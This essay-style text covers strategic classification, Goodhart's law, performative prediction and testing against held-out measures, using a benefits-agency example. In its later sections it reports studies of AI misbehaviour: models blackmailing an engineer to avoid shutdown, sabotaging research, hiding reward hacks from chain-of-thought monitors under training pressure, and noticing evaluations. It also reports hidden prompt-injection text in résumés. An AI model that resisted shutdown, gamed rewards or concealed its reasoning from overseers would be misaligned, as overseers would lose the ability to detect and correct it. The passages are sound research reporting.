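In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues describe classification as a game with two moves. The controller publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people by their features. Each person then changes those features only if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of the change. The controller aims to maximise the share of people whom the rule classifies correctly according to their original features. In one example, a school selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which is highly correlated with success at school. Parents who hear about this can fill an attic with unread books to get their child accepted.

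Suppose the benefits agency also awards training grants, and wants them to go to applicants whose true score is at least 50. A grant is worth 1 to each applicant, and each extra point of score costs 0.5, so applicants will add up to 2 points to get one. If the threshold is 50, everyone between 48 and 50 moves up and gets a grant they shouldn't have. If the agency raises the threshold to 52, only applicants with a true score above 50 find it worth reaching, and all its decisions are correct. But applicants between 50 and 52 now have to raise their scores to get a grant they already deserved. Someone at 50.5, for example, spends 0.75 to get a grant worth 1. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses the same two thresholds to illustrate this burden.

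The higher threshold is worse for people who find it harder to change their score. Suppose there are 100 applicants at each point on the scale, and half of them pay 1 for each point they add because they need paid help with the form. These applicants will raise their score by only 1 point.

| Threshold | Unqualified applicants accepted | Qualified applicants rejected | Qualified applicants who pay to get in |
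|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 52 | 0 | 50 | 150 |

All 50 qualified applicants who miss out at a threshold of 52 have the higher costs. Any threshold between 51 and 52 produces 50 mistakes, so within that range the agency is only choosing who bears them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds more generally that making a rule more robust to gaming increases the burden on individuals and widens the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

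Hardt and colleagues prove that a controller can learn a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples if the cost of moving from features x to features y has the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. For example, moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. The best rule then accepts people whose features would be expensive enough to acquire. For costs in general, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that the form Hardt and colleagues assume is unrealistic because it makes every change free in at least one direction. A claimant might need forged documents to report a household of three as four, or a household of four as three.

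### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues treat every change as gaming, but an applicant who gains two points by taking a course may have become a better candidate. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can encourage effort that leads to real improvement.

They give the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. In a simple version, an hour of study adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework only. If only the test counted, the student would do best to cheat. If each counts for half, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Study is the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

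If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, no choice of weights would make studying the best choice. The student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no mixture of other activities produces features at least as good for less effort, some weighted sum of the features will make the desired effort the best choice.

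Virginia Eubanks warns that if a child welfare risk score counts a family's past use of public services such as food stamps, parents may avoid those services for fear of a high score. The benefits agency's count of reported changes gives people a similar reason not to report them, because saying nothing takes less effort than reporting accurately and lowers the score more.

Whether people manipulate their score or improve also depends on how close they are to the threshold. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models manipulation as costing less than improvement but sometimes failing, whereas improvement always works. People close to the threshold manipulate, and some of those further away improve if the cost is low enough. Moving the threshold changes where people switch between the two, but the overall pattern depends only on how much each option costs and how well it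 works. An agency that wants more applicants to improve may therefore achieve more by paying for courses than by adjusting the threshold.

Repeated decisions help too, because an improvement can last. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that nobody will choose to improve if (1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻, where c⁺ and c⁻ are the costs per unit of improving and of gaming. Here β is how much people care about later decisions and γ is how much of an improvement they retain, and both are below 1. If improving costs 1 and gaming costs 0.5, no rule for a single decision can encourage improvement. But if decisions are repeated and βγ is 0.7, the effective cost of improving falls to 0.3, below the cost of gaming, and a suitable series of decisions may encourage it.

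### When decisions change the data

People's responses also enter the data the agency uses to train its next model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model. Suppose real overpayments in one kind of file average €400, and officers record that amount on average when they see no prediction. When they see one, they lean towards it in doubtful cases and record an extra 50 cents for every euro predicted. A model trained on the old records predicts €400, so officers record €600. The retrained model predicts €600, and officers record €700. With further retraining, both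 figures approach €800, the point at which they agree. The average prediction then matches the agency's records exactly but is twice the real overpayment.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let ε be the most the data can shift for each unit change in the model's parameters. Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where γ is a lower limit on how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ/β is 1, and in the officers' case ε is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to €800. If officers recorded €1.20 more for every euro predicted, the predictions would go from €400 to €880 to €1,456 and keep rising. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, confirms that the guarantee disappears if any of its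 assumptions fails.

Retraining can also make the model alternate forever between two rankings. Suppose traders declare all their cash when the model ranks them as high-risk and hide some when it ranks them as low-risk. If they are ranked as high-risk one year, they declare everything, so the retrained model ranks them as low-risk the next year. They then hide cash, which leads the following model to rank them as high-risk again, so every new model is wrong about them.

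A stable point may not have the smallest prediction error, even if it describes the real outcomes accurately. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. For example, the coin might land heads 70 per cent of the time when the model predicts 50 per cent, with the chance of heads rising by one percentage point for every five that the prediction rises. At the stable point, the prediction and the chance of heads are both 75 per cent. A prediction of 83 per cent has a smaller average squared error, although the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

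*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to a stable point with the largest error of any model. In that case, an agency that assumed its model was good because it had stopped changing would have settled on the worst one available. Minimising error isn't necessarily safe either, since a bank could make defaults more predictable by charging rates that few customers could pay.

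### Correcting a score for known manipulation

Hennessy and Goodhart calculate how far a score drifts when people know the formula and the controller knows what manipulation costs them. They call their approach structural because it models people's choices instead of assuming that past patterns will continue.

In this model, the controller fits weights to honest data from the past. If a feature has weight b, a person who adds an amount a to it raises their score by ba. If adding a has a cost of ca²/2, the best amount is b/c, which raises the score by b²/c. With c = 1 and two features with weights 2 and 1, everyone adds 2 units to the first and 1 unit to the second, and every score is 2² + 1² = 5 points too high. The controller can correct this by subtracting 5 points from each score. Nobody then gains from the manipulation, but each person still spends 2.5 on it, because anyone who stopped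 would score 5 points too low.

If the cost of changing a feature depends on the percentage change, as it may when companies inflate their accounts, large true values rise by more than small ones and the controller has to reduce the weights. Suppose a feature had a weight of 1.5 in the honest data, and people respond to a weight of 1 by inflating the feature by half. Publishing a weight of 1 then gives the right prediction, because 1 times the inflated value equals 1.5 times the true value. More generally, Hennessy and Goodhart recommend taking each candidate formula, altering the training data as people would alter their features in response to it, and choosing the formula with the smallest error on the altered data.

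Smaller weights also give people less reason to manipulate. But statisticians who care only about prediction error choose larger weights than they would if they also considered the burden manipulation places on people. Averaging two models that use entirely different features can reduce that burden by up to half.

The corrections work this neatly because manipulation is equally hard for everyone and its difficulty is known. Suppose a feature has weight 2, and c is 1 for half the applicants and 2 for the other half. The first group gains 4 points and the second gains 2. Subtracting the average of 3 leaves the first group's scores a point too high and the second group's a point too low, so the people who found manipulation harder lose out again. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik showing that such differences make it impossible to remove the bias completely.

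### Evidence from hiring

Language models have made it much easier to change a written application. In the grant example, if each point cost 0.05 instead of 0.5, applicants up to 20 points below the threshold would find it worthwhile to raise their scores.

In April 2023 the online labour market Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for a job with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs over eight months, and compared workers with and without access to the tool, before and after its launch. Access increased how closely letters were tailored to the job by 0.16 standard deviations. It also appeared to raise the chance of a reply from the employer by 5.2 per cent, but that estimate was not robust.

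The correlation between tailoring and replies then fell by 52 per cent, including for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22 per cent. These are before-and-after comparisons, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the tool may not explain the whole change.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to estimate how such a loss could affect hiring. Before language models, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as much as a $26 lower bid. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. In a simulated market where employers could learn nothing about ability from applications, they hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and those from the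 bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion after the real launch, but these overall figures could stay the same even if different workers got the jobs.

In both studies, people made the hiring decisions. Applicants have another reason to adapt when a language model does the screening. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models consistently favour résumés they wrote themselves over ones written by people, even after controlling for quality. An applicant who guesses which model an employer uses could therefore gain by having that model rewrite their résumé, without becoming better at the job.

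Some applicants hide text in their résumés that software can read but people can't see. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés and found such text in about 1 per cent. They estimate that 14 per cent of the flagged résumés were false alarms. In the dataset covering more years, the share was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, then fell to 0.67 per cent by late 2025. More than 90 per cent of the hidden text was professional content such as lists of skills, and applicants were already using it before language models became common in screening. The figures are therefore good evidence of gaming, but weaker evidence that language models caused it. Zhang and colleagues also mention researchers who tried to manipulate the peer review of their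 own papers in 2025 with text aimed at language models.

People may change how they present themselves even if they know nothing about the rule. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 1,789 people ranked eight qualities by how well each one described them, and the ranking decided whether they could join a paid research pool. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked analytical qualities higher than those who expected a person. In another study, participants described themselves twice, once for assessment by AI and once for assessment by a person. With a cut-off of 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking, 27 per cent would have been selected only under AI assessment. Some of those cases are probably due to chance, because people don't give exactly the same answers twice.

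People described themselves differently to an algorithm than to a human assessor because of what they believed about AI. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to consider that an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, the difference mostly disappeared. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision reduced the difference but did not remove it.

### Choosing a response

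**Secrecy** is the easiest response, but it isn't dependable. Hardt and colleagues point out that a rule can leak and that outsiders can often infer it from decisions, though they accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models applicants who have to estimate an unpublished rule from the data they can observe. An adviser who has handled hundreds of claims can do this far better than a claimant who has seen only their own, so secrecy favours well-connected people and leaves everyone else to guess. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real job applicants who did not know how a company assessed them. Those who more strongly suspected an algorithm reported changing their behaviour more, though the correlation was only 0.12.

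Features that are hard to fake usually offer better protection. The agency could take earnings from payroll records instead of the claimant's form. The best features are ones people can't fake without defeating their own purpose. For example, a spammer could get past a filter by removing the link to malware, but the message would then be useless to the spammer. However, honest people may lack these features too. Cui and colleagues warn that relying on work history may favour established workers over newcomers, and an honest trader's cash income won't appear in payroll records.

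**Random checks** make gaming riskier without raising the threshold for honest applicants. Suppose the agency verifies one in five successful grant applications, takes back any grant that depended on a false entry and adds a fine of twice the grant's value. The expected loss from cheating is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times the value of the grant, so applicants would add at most 0.8 points instead of 2. Checking one in three would remove the incentive. At the agency's usual rate of one file in 100, applicants would still add up to 1.94 points, so random checks need either a high rate or severe penalties. Severe penalties are dangerous if officers can't reliably distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. Checks also don't prevent legal gaming, such as buying books that nobody reads.

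Randomising the decision itself can remove the incentive to raise a score, even when nobody has lied. Suppose the chance of a grant rises evenly from zero at a score of 48.8 to certainty at 51.2. If the grant is worth 1, an extra point adds about 0.42 to its expected value but costs at least 0.5, so nobody benefits from raising their score. The agency wrongly accepts 30 applicants and wrongly rejects 30, which is 10 more mistakes than with a threshold of 51, but no qualified applicant has to spend anything on raising their score. This seems a good trade-off for a training grant. It would be much harder to defend for a benefit that people need for rent, because two households with the same score could get different decisions.

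To design a rule that anticipates how people will respond, such as a higher threshold or Hennessy and Goodhart's corrections, the controller must know how difficult or expensive each change is for people. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a controller who doesn't know this and proposes a new rule in each round as people arrive. This approach suits a spam filter, which handles many messages a day and can tolerate some bad rounds, better than an agency that makes one selection a year.

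The agency should start by removing the count of reported changes from the model it uses for benefit checks. Suppose this would reduce the overpayments it recovers from €80,000 to €76,000. Suppose also that 5,000 claimants have a change to report each year, and that the count leads just 1 in 100 of them not to report it, and each is overpaid by an average of €200. Keeping the count would then cause €10,000 of new overpayments while recovering only an extra €4,000.

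## Testing the system against measures it was not optimised for

To find out whether the checks do any good, the agency's managers need a measure that the software was not optimised for. They can't use recorded overpayment, because the software ranks files by its prediction of that quantity and could do well on it even if the checks harmed more people than they helped. Whatever measure they choose must also stay out of the software's objective, because it stops being informative once someone optimises for it.

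### Held-out data and held-out measures

Machine learning developers have a similar problem with overfitting, when a model learns quirks of its training data that don't recur elsewhere. They set aside part of the data as a validation set and never train on it, so a good score there is evidence that the model has learned something general. The essay *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes doing the same with goals. People describe what they want in many overlapping ways, give some of the descriptions to the optimiser as the target goal, and keep the rest as a validation goal. For a machine that fetches coffee, the target might be hot coffee on the desk within five minutes. The validation goal might be that there are no loud noises, the same number of people remain in the house and the building's energy use stays normal. A plan that meets these conditions without being optimised for them is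 probably sensible, but if it breaks them, the target needs more work.

An ordinary validation set would catch the €800 of prediction error in the benefits agency's first example file, but not the €500 of hardship, because the labels don't include hardship. To detect it, the agency also has to test the system against a measure it was not optimised for, such as whether the household was behind with its rent six months after the check.

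Holding back part of a goal can also lose more than holding back part of a data set. A data set has thousands of similar examples, so a developer can remove a tenth of them and lose little. A goal may have only a few parts, and the software doesn't optimise for any part that the agency holds back. The agency should therefore include the hardship it can predict, such as suspensions, in the objective rather than reserve it as a test. It should test the result with something that ought to improve as a consequence, such as rent arrears.

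A validation goal can also become less reliable when people reuse it. Suppose a worthless change to the software has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the developers try 20 such changes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent. The essay acknowledges that reworking a goal until it passes amounts to training on the validation set. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that AI models learn to perform for the test because benchmarks feed directly into the reward that the models optimise. Benchmarks are part of the reward only where developers put them there, but keeping them out is not enough because developers who choose between versions by their test results, as in the example of the 20 changes, are also optimising for the test.

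According to the essay, the main flaw is that a planner that knows about the validation step will treat it as an obstacle. Ranking software doesn't know about the step, but the agency's officers do, and they might keep paying households they expect auditors to interview. Language models can also detect signs that they are being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report on that model, the blogger thezvi notes that the model's awareness of evaluations is much higher and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

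A commenter on the essay objected that a validation goal can rule out good solutions nobody expected. The essay's author replied that the goal should contain only things people want. By that standard, "no loud noises" is a good condition for the coffee machine, but "uses the kettle in the kitchen" mostly describes how people expect it to make the coffee. The agency would also be confusing what it expects with what it wants if it failed the software for choosing different files than the officers did.

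### Cancers that screening missed

Software that helps radiologists read mammograms is easy to judge by how many cancers they find with it, but that number can rise because they find more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers is a closer measure of what screening is for. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

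*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial whose main outcome was interval cancers. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI. The software allocated each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. Interval cancers come to light only after screening, so they could not have influenced how anyone read the images.

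| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Earlier results from the trial had shown 29 per cent more cancers detected and 44 per cent less reading for radiologists, with no increase in false positives, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The 12 per cent fall in interval cancers was not significant (p = 0.41). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth. The trial narrowly met its aim of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than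 20 per cent.

Sensitivity depends partly on how many cancers are found at screening, so it can rise even if the number of interval cancers does not fall. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, there were 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other. Applying the rates in the table gives about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without. If the extra cancers found with AI had all been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8 per cent to 338 ÷ (338 + 93) ≈ 78.4 per cent, about two thirds of the improvement.

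Outcomes closer to the real goal are often rarer, which makes them harder to measure. The trial would have needed about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. Even the rise in detection was not statistically significant at first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without (p = 0.052).

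The breakdown of interval cancers is encouraging. With AI, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 without, and 38 were larger or more advanced tumours, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these counts descriptively, without formal tests. A health service could reasonably adopt the software because it saves work without any sign of harm, but it should not yet promise women that fewer cancers will be missed.

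### What Twitter users said they wanted

Testers can also ask people what they want. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as how likely a user was to reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for two minutes. Its own experiments had found that this ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so the company was getting what it optimised for.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's algorithm showed users what they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. The researchers had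 registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not choose the most striking results afterwards.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological list, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the list's political tweets. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. A tester who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the algorithm was slightly better than the chronological list and missed the lower ratings of its political tweets.

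Milli and colleagues then used stated preferences as the objective, sorting each user's 20 or so tweets by that user's own answers and keeping the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. However, almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The users' answers could no longer serve as a test, because the new ranking was bound to do well on them. The researchers could see the problem because they had measured hostility separately. When they broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without readers seeing more tweets from their own side.

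The re-ranking is weaker evidence than the main comparison. It was exploratory, and the algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Stated preferences have faults too, because people may say they want to read things they would ignore. But engagement data has different faults, and a test is most useful when it doesn't share the faults of the objective.

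### Training on cases like the test

The AI company Anthropic had earlier found that language models, including its own Claude models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour away. The main tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. A separate automated audit covered a broader range of misbehaviour.

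Researchers trained the model Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and showed the assistant refusing to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour in the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethical obligations reduced it to about 3 per cent, and nearly tripling the amount of this data reduced it to about 1 per cent. However, training on examples like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on the held-out audit.

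In another set of examples, which looked much less like the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. With 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this material, the model did as well on the tests as it had with about 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. It also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. They saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model they had trained on test-like cases. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

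The audit deserves more weight than the low test scores, even for the model trained on advice, because Kutasov and colleagues had already used the dilemma tests to choose between many variants of their data. However, they say the audit covers a finite set of failures and can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

### When the measure enters the objective

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The written reasoning is a useful measure as long as the model gains no reward by leaving shortcuts out of it.

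Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

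Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 unmentioned and 89 mentioned. If hacks increased by 26 per cent, as the signs suggest, there were 126 at the end, about 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned. The number of unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, but a developer who tracked the problem by counting suspicious words would have thought that it had shrunk by more than half.

This is a single small run, and signs of hacking in a solution are only a proxy for hacking. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. Elsewhere in the report, in a passage thezvi quotes, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

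When developers keep a measure out of the objective, they give up a signal that might have improved the system. They also can't keep it out perfectly. A test is pointless if it never changes anyone's decision, but each time developers change the system because of a result, they optimise for the test a little. The practical aim is to respond to a bad result by looking for its cause. If the agency finds that rent arrears have risen, it should find out why and fix the problem, for example by waiting to hear from claimants before it suspends payments. Rewarding officers for reporting fewer arrears would soon leave the agency with less information and just as many households in debt.

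### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Even an independent measure can miss rare failures. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. It falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So after n cases without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

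| Random cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 100 checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 year |
| 300 | 1% | 3 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 years |

The officers' own choices cause about one eviction in 10,000 checks. The agency would therefore need 300 years of checks without an eviction to be confident that its software was no worse.

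The bound also depends on three conditions. The cases must be a random sample of those the system will act on. If the agency tested 300 files drawn from all 10,000, only about three would be among the software's top 100, so finding no failures would provide almost no evidence about those 100. Testers must also recognise failures. If they notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Finally, the cases must resemble future ones, which they may not once claimants have learned how the software ranks them.

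Tests can miss rare failures that become numerous when a system is used at scale. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a test of 1,000 cases without failing. If it then makes a million decisions, it will fail about 100 times.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer cases

Researchers have developed methods for testing language models that use more information from each test case than whether the model failed. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability of producing a specified kind of harmful answer. That probability can differ between questions even when it is far too small to show up in a few trials.

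*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the worst questions in a test to forecast how likely the worst question in a much larger deployment is to produce a harmful answer. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, on a scale where many distributions have an approximately straight tail. On this assumption, the logarithm of the worst probability follows a power law in the number of questions. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 10⁻⁸ chance of a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, and the power law implies that it will halve again with each tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 questions would have a 1 per cent chance, the worst of 100,000 a 10 per cent chance and the worst of a million a 32 per cent chance. A developer could get this warning from a test in which no harmful answer appeared. But the forecast extrapolates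 a long way from ten points, and the paper acknowledges that the test may be too small to capture how the extreme tail behaves.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also estimates the risk of each question and then applies extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If F(τ) is the share of questions whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 1 question in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 new questions will. The formula assumes that the new questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test questions. People trying to make the model misbehave will violate that assumption. The paper's test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, or 7,725 in total, with 30 per cent used for evaluation and the rest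 to simulate deployment. If paraphrases of the same question were in both sets, forecasting would have been easier than it is with new topics.

Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that sets increasing score levels and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level given that the previous one has been reached. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the event has a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 cases per step, the method uses 6,000 cases, whereas direct sampling would need about 3 million to produce three failures. The method requires a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure, and a way to generate new cases at each level.

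The same paper warns that a common simplification can distort such estimates. Researchers often transform a network's internal values to remove correlations between them, but the transformed values can still depend on each other and have heavy tails. In practice, this mainly leads to overestimates of the probability of rare events. Overestimating is usually the safer error, though it could lead someone to reject a useful system. The paper also proposes a rule for scoring estimators. The score stays finite even when an estimator returns exactly zero, and the user can choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

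All these methods suit systems that developers can easily run thousands of times. The agency can rank its files as often as it likes, but it can't find out whether a check leads to an eviction without carrying out the check. It can still break a rare event into measurable intermediate steps. For harms without such steps, a limit on optimisation such as a quantilizer is a better safeguard than a slightly longer test.

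### A test plan for the agency

Before it looks at any results, the agency should decide which measures to keep out of the objective and who will hold them. One suitable measure is a reassessment of what each claimant was owed, made by a second officer who doesn't see the score. This would reveal whether the first officer had leaned towards the prediction. Another is rent arrears, which an interviewer can ask households about six months later.

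The developers can use the second officers' assessments to improve the model. An audit team outside the software department should receive the interviews and give the managers one result at the end of the year. If the developers rework the model after several bad results in a row, rent arrears will gradually become part of what they optimise. The agency should then put arrears into the objective openly and choose something else as its test.

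To find out whether the software is better than the officers, the agency needs to have both choose files in the same year. Each could list 100 files, and the agency could draw 50 at random from each list. The officers who carry out the checks shouldn't know which list a file came from. With suspensions capped at 20, the software's choices should be worth about €700 per check, compared with €650 for the officers' choices. If the value of a check has a standard deviation of €1,000, the difference between the two averages will have a margin of error of about €390. Detecting a real difference of €50 would take about 6,300 checks from each list, which would take more than a century at 50 a year.

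The trial therefore can't confirm a small gain, but it can detect serious harm. If 10 per cent of households on the officers' list and 35 per cent on the software's list were in arrears, 50 interviews from each would detect the difference more than four times in five. The managers should follow the Swedish trial and decide in advance how large an increase in arrears they could tolerate. If arrears were 10 per cent on both lists, the margin of error for the difference would be about 12 percentage points after one year and 7 after three. If the managers can't accept a possible 12-point increase, they should continue the trial beyond the first year before giving the software all 100 checks.

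They should also name one or two groups in advance, such as traders, for whom they want separate results. Fifty files are too few to split into many groups, and anyone who compares 20 groups is likely to find an alarming difference in one by chance.

The agency can estimate the eviction rate from the steps that lead to eviction. Suppose that officers suspend payments in 20 per cent of checks, that one suspension in ten lasts more than six weeks, and that one in 200 of these long suspensions ends in eviction. The estimated rate is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 checks. The agency can measure suspensions directly, but it would need several years of records to find how many last more than six weeks, and figures from other agencies or the courts to find how many of those end in eviction. The estimate omits evictions that happen in other ways, such as after a demand for repayment,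 and assumes that the later steps are equally likely for the files that the software picks. But if a trial without the cap led to suspensions in 60 per cent of the software's files, the estimated eviction rate would triple to 3 in 10,000, and the managers would know within a year, probably before anyone had lost a home.

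## Monitoring, stopping and correcting a system in use

Before launch, the agency can test its software only on current claimants, officers and benefit rules. All of these change once the system is in use, partly in response to it. Managers therefore need a way to detect when the score has stopped tracking what they want, and a way to respond.

### Warning signals and what they miss

One sign of Goodhart's law is a proxy that keeps rising while an independent outcome stays flat. Suppose the average predicted overpayment in the top 100 files rises from €1,100 to €1,400 in a year, but second officers who don't see the score still find an average of €800. The software used to overstate overpayments by an average of €300 and now overstates them by €600. A real fall of €200 in the second officers' average could go unnoticed, because if their figures have a standard deviation of €1,000, the difference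 between two years' averages has a margin of error of about €280. Some outcomes, such as rent arrears six months after a check, can also only be measured later.

Successful appeals are stronger evidence of error, because someone independent has looked at the case. But they reveal only the errors that people contest. Suppose that over ten years the agency demands repayment from 500 employees and 500 traders, and only those wrongly charged appeal.

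| | Employees | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong demands | 50 | 150 |
| Share of wrongly charged people who appeal | 50% | 10% |
| Successful appeals | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong demands that nobody appeals | 25 | 135 |

Traders received three times as many wrong demands as employees, but the appeals make the problem look bigger among employees. The agency can correct for this by re-examining a random sample of demands that nobody appealed. In a sample of 60 from each group, it would find about 3 wrong demands among employees and 17 among traders.

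People have many reasons not to appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), an Australian study of how four agencies respond to tribunal rulings, notes that some lack the resources, capacity or knowledge to do so. Rulings can also come too late to be very useful as warnings. The median case took 16 weeks for the welfare agency, Services Australia, but 127 weeks for the Department of Home Affairs. An agency can also improve its tribunal record by settling the cases it expects to lose. The Ombudsman therefore recommends that agencies report settlements and withdrawals to senior managers every quarter, along with the share of decisions that the tribunal overturns.

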